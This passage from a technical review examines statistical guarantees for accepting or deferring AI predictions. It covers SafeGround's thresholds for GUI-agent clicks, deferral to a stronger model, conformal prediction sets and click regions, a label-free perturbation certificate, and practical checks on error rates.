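The user states an allowed error rate. SafeGround then looks for the loosest threshold at which the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate among accepted labelled clicks stays within that limit. This is stricter than requiring only the observed error rate to stay within it. For example, if the allowed rate is 34% and 150 clicks are accepted, only about 40 (27%) may be wrong.

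The intended guarantee is that, with at least 95% probability over the draw of labelled cases, the error rate among future accepted clicks will be no higher than the allowed rate. This rate applies to accepted clicks as a group, so an allowed rate of 34% could be met with 10% errors on web forms and 60% on engineering software.

The proof covers a threshold fixed in advance. The published algorithm tries the score of every labelled case as a threshold and keeps the loosest that passes, without correcting for the search, so the 95% guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the threshold it returns. Wang and colleagues found that, over 100 random splits of the data, the average error rate among accepted clicks stayed below the allowed rate for every model. This is reassuring, but an average doesn't show how often a split exceeds the allowed rate, which is what the guarantee covers.

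A rule can always meet its error limit by accepting almost nothing, so the share of correct clicks it keeps also matters. Suppose a model is right on 52.4% of screenshots, and a rule accepts half of its clicks with 66% accuracy. The accepted correct clicks are then 33% of all clicks, or 63% of the correct ones. Wang and colleagues report these shares only in graphs, which show that their score kept more correct clicks than output probability did at the same allowed error rate. At strict limits such as 0.38, output probability often had no valid threshold.

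### Passing doubtful clicks to a stronger model

In the final experiment, a small local model handled the accepted clicks and Gemini 3 Pro handled the rest. Wang and colleagues set the threshold on a fifth of the screenshots and tested on the others. Gemini alone was right on 53.28% of the test screenshots. These are the results at an allowed error rate of 0.34:

| Local model | Alone | With doubtful clicks passed to Gemini | Difference from Gemini alone |
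|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 52.41% | 58.66% | +5.38 points |
| GUI-Actor-2.5VL-7B | 45.69% | 55.18% | +1.90 |
| GUI-Actor-2VL-7B | 40.79% | 55.18% | +1.90 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.58% | 53.68% | +0.40 |
| Holo1.5-3B | 45.45% | 53.44% | +0.16 |
| GTA1-7B | 46.88% | No valid threshold | |

A combination can be more accurate than either model alone if the local model is more accurate than Gemini on the clicks it keeps. The gain over Gemini equals the share of clicks the local model keeps multiplied by its advantage on them. If Holo1.5-7B kept half of the clicks, it must have been about 11 points more accurate than Gemini on that half. The smallest gains in the table come from a few screenshots out of about 1,265 and could easily be chance.

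The best result is an improvement, but its error limit of 0.34 allows up to about a third of the accepted clicks to be wrong, and the limit doesn't cover the clicks sent to Gemini. The combined system was still wrong on 41% of screenshots, which is too many for a task like approving payments.

Asking for a lower error rate may not help. Wang and colleagues point out that some wrong clicks have very low uncertainty, so no threshold can separate them from correct ones. A threshold must accept or reject all the clicks that share the lowest score of 0.02. If 30% of those clicks are wrong, even the strictest threshold that still accepts clicks has an error rate of 30%.

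Kumar and colleagues met the same obstacle in ARGUS, their comparison of click scores, which used a related method that limits the expected error rate. With a limit of 20%, only the best scores had a useful threshold on ScreenSpot-Pro, namely those computed from hidden states and one that combines output probability with agreement among samples. On the easier ScreenSpot-v2, every score had a usable threshold, but this means little because the open models' error rates were already below the limit, at about 5% to 12%.

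### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible answers instead of accepting or deferring a single one. The user chooses how often the set must contain the right answer, and the method makes the set as large as that requires.

Suppose the target is 90% and the user has 99 labelled reference images. For each image, the user adds up the classifier's probabilities from the most likely label down to the right one. The 90th smallest of the 99 totals, say 0.93, becomes the threshold. A new photograph gets probabilities of 0.60 for "fox", 0.25 for "dog", 0.10 for "wolf" and 0.05 for "cat", so the running totals are 0.60, 0.85, 0.95 and 1. The set contains "fox" and "dog", the labels whose totals don't exceed 0.93.

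If the new image is drawn in the same way as the reference images, the total for its correct label is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 totals. It therefore has a 90% chance of being one of the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct label. This chance doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy, but a poor classifier produces large sets.

The phrase "just like the reference images" refers to *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the reference and new cases is equally likely. Randomly splitting one collection satisfies this condition. It may not hold if a hospital sets its threshold on last year's scans and then buys a different scanner, or if some diseases become more or less common.

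The 90% also applies to all images together, not to any group that a user selects afterwards. Out of 1,000 sets, about 100 will miss the right label. If the user acts only on the 600 sets that contain a single label, and 90 of the misses are among them, 15% of those decisions are wrong. To limit errors among accepted predictions, a user needs a bound on the error rate within that group, as in SafeGround.

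Averaging predictions over perturbed copies of an input can make these sets smaller and therefore more useful. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* reports reductions of about 10% when the data hadn't changed and 14% when they had. With a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, the average set fell from 37.8 labels to 31.2 at a coverage target of 99%, from 5.6 to 4.9 at 95%, and from 2.5 to 2.3 at 90%.

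Averaging corrected the top answer in only 3% of the sets that shrank. More often, it moved the right label up from far down the list, for example from 200th place to 100th, so the set could include fewer labels. This method relies on averaging across views rather than on how much they disagree.

The method used a fifth of the labelled images to learn how much weight to give each of 12 perturbations, and the rest to set the threshold. Using the same images for both steps could have broken exchangeability, because the weights would have fitted the reference images better than new ones.

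### Regions around a click

Kumar and colleagues applied conformal prediction to clicks by drawing a disc around each one, large enough to contain the centre of the target 90% of the time. In the simplest version, every disc has the same radius, which is the distance from the target's centre within which 90% of the labelled clicks fell.

A second version adapts the radius to an uncertainty score. It divides each labelled distance by that click's score, finds the 90% point of the results, and multiplies that value by each new click's score. If the 90% point is 1,000 pixels, a click with an uncertainty of 0.2 gets a radius of 200 pixels and one with 0.9 gets 900.

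Kumar and colleagues summarise the reduction in radius as 40% to 60% when the score is well calibrated, but the four cases they describe in detail show smaller reductions of 20% to 35%. For POINTS-GUI-G-8B on the OSWorld-G desktop screenshots, the radius fell from 743 to 481 pixels. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B on ScreenSpot-Pro, it fell from 1,124 to 900 pixels, and a disc of that size can cover 31% of a 4K screen. A system can't use such a large disc to choose which button to press, but it could have reason to stop if the disc contains a "delete" button.

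On the open models, both versions came within one percentage point of the 90% coverage target. Coverage fell short for Gemini 3.1 Pro on ScreenSpot-Pro, even with the fixed radius. The discs contained the target's centre in 92.6%, 88.4% and 79.5% of cases, when the coverage targets were 95%, 90% and 80%.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a mismatch between the labelled and test cases, but they split the same collection at random, which should make the cases exchangeable. A simpler cause may be their formula for the radius, which takes the plain 90% point of the labelled distances without the small adjustment that counts the new case. Their ScreenSpot-v2 test of Gemini used 300 screenshots. If the ScreenSpot-Pro test was as small, a fifth of it would leave 60 labelled clicks, and the missing adjustment alone would give average coverage of about 93.4%, 88.5% and 78.7%.

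Either way, they are right to recommend starting with the fixed radius or another cautious version and switching to the adaptive one only after checking its coverage on the target data. A real mismatch, such as a new model version that reports coordinates differently, could reduce coverage much more than this.

### A guarantee without labels

Kalita and Singh use the same conformal argument to guarantee instead that mild perturbations won't change a label. They build on their inequality showing that a label can flip only if the logit margin is at most √2 times the logit displacement.

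The user runs the classifier on a set of unlabelled reference images and their views. For each image, the user records √2 times the largest displacement that any perturbation caused. With 99 images and a tolerance of 5%, the 95th smallest of these values becomes the threshold. The rule certifies a new image if its margin exceeds the threshold. The new image needs no views, so this takes a single run of the classifier. If the new image is exchangeable with the reference images, the chance that the rule certifies it and some perturbation flips its label is at most 5%.

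The procedure doesn't use the correct answer, so it needs no labels. This also means it can certify a wrong prediction as easily as a right one if the margin is large.

Kalita and Singh tested the certificate in 84 runs. At a tolerance of 5%, it covered an average of 23.2% of images. The share of all images that were certified and then flipped was 0.02%, and 0.3% in the worst run. Certified predictions were right 98.9% of the time, and the others 82.6%. The certificate is therefore a useful filter, but its guarantee doesn't cover this accuracy, which comes from selecting images with large margins.

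The guarantee that at most 5% of all images will be certified and then flip is also weak when the rule certifies few images. With convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the rule certified only 1.2% of images, so the guarantee would hold even if every certified label flipped. With vision transformers on STL-10, it certified 63.5%, so at most about 8% of the certified labels will flip.

On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, the threshold set on clean images certified between 0.02% and 0.8% of the images, and none of the certified labels flipped. The certificate failed safely in this test because it left nearly all images uncertified. But the guarantee no longer applied, and larger displacements on other data could make the threshold too low.

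### Checks before relying on a score

The labelled cases must come from the setting where the system will work, with the same model version, image source and mix of cases. Data from elsewhere can mislead even when they look similar. For example, weights fitted to other corruptions made the ranking on blurred pictures worse. The cases also must not have been used to choose the perturbations, the formula or the wording of an instruction. Conditions change after deployment, so the user should keep checking a random sample of accepted predictions. If 59 of them from one month contain no errors, the bound of 4.95% holds for that month.

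Where the model reports probabilities, the user should put the single-run confidence through the same procedure and compare how many correct predictions each score retains at the same allowed error rate. If the agreement score doesn't retain clearly more, the extra runs are wasted. For a closed model, the user can prompt for a confidence level and use that in place of the probabilities.

The error rate among accepted predictions should be reported with its upper bound and the share of predictions accepted. It should also be reported separately for each group that matters, such as rare diseases or irreversible clicks, because a low average can hide a high rate in a small group. Bounding a group's error rate requires enough accepted cases from that group. Even if ten accepted cases of a rare disease contain no errors, the upper bound is still 26%.

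The user should also count how many of the model's errors stay the same across views, because these errors limit how far any agreement threshold can lower the error rate. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of cases and gives the same answer on every view for 90% of its correct predictions. If the user accepts only unanimous predictions, the error rate can be 5% only if fewer than 19% of the errors are unanimous. In the finance study by Zhang and colleagues, 60% of wrong answers had high agreement. If 60% of the errors in this example were unanimous, 14% of the accepted predictions would be wrong, and more views of the same kind wouldn't lower that figure much. The user would need a different source of evidence, such as a second model with different faults or a person who checks accepted answers as well as rejected ones.
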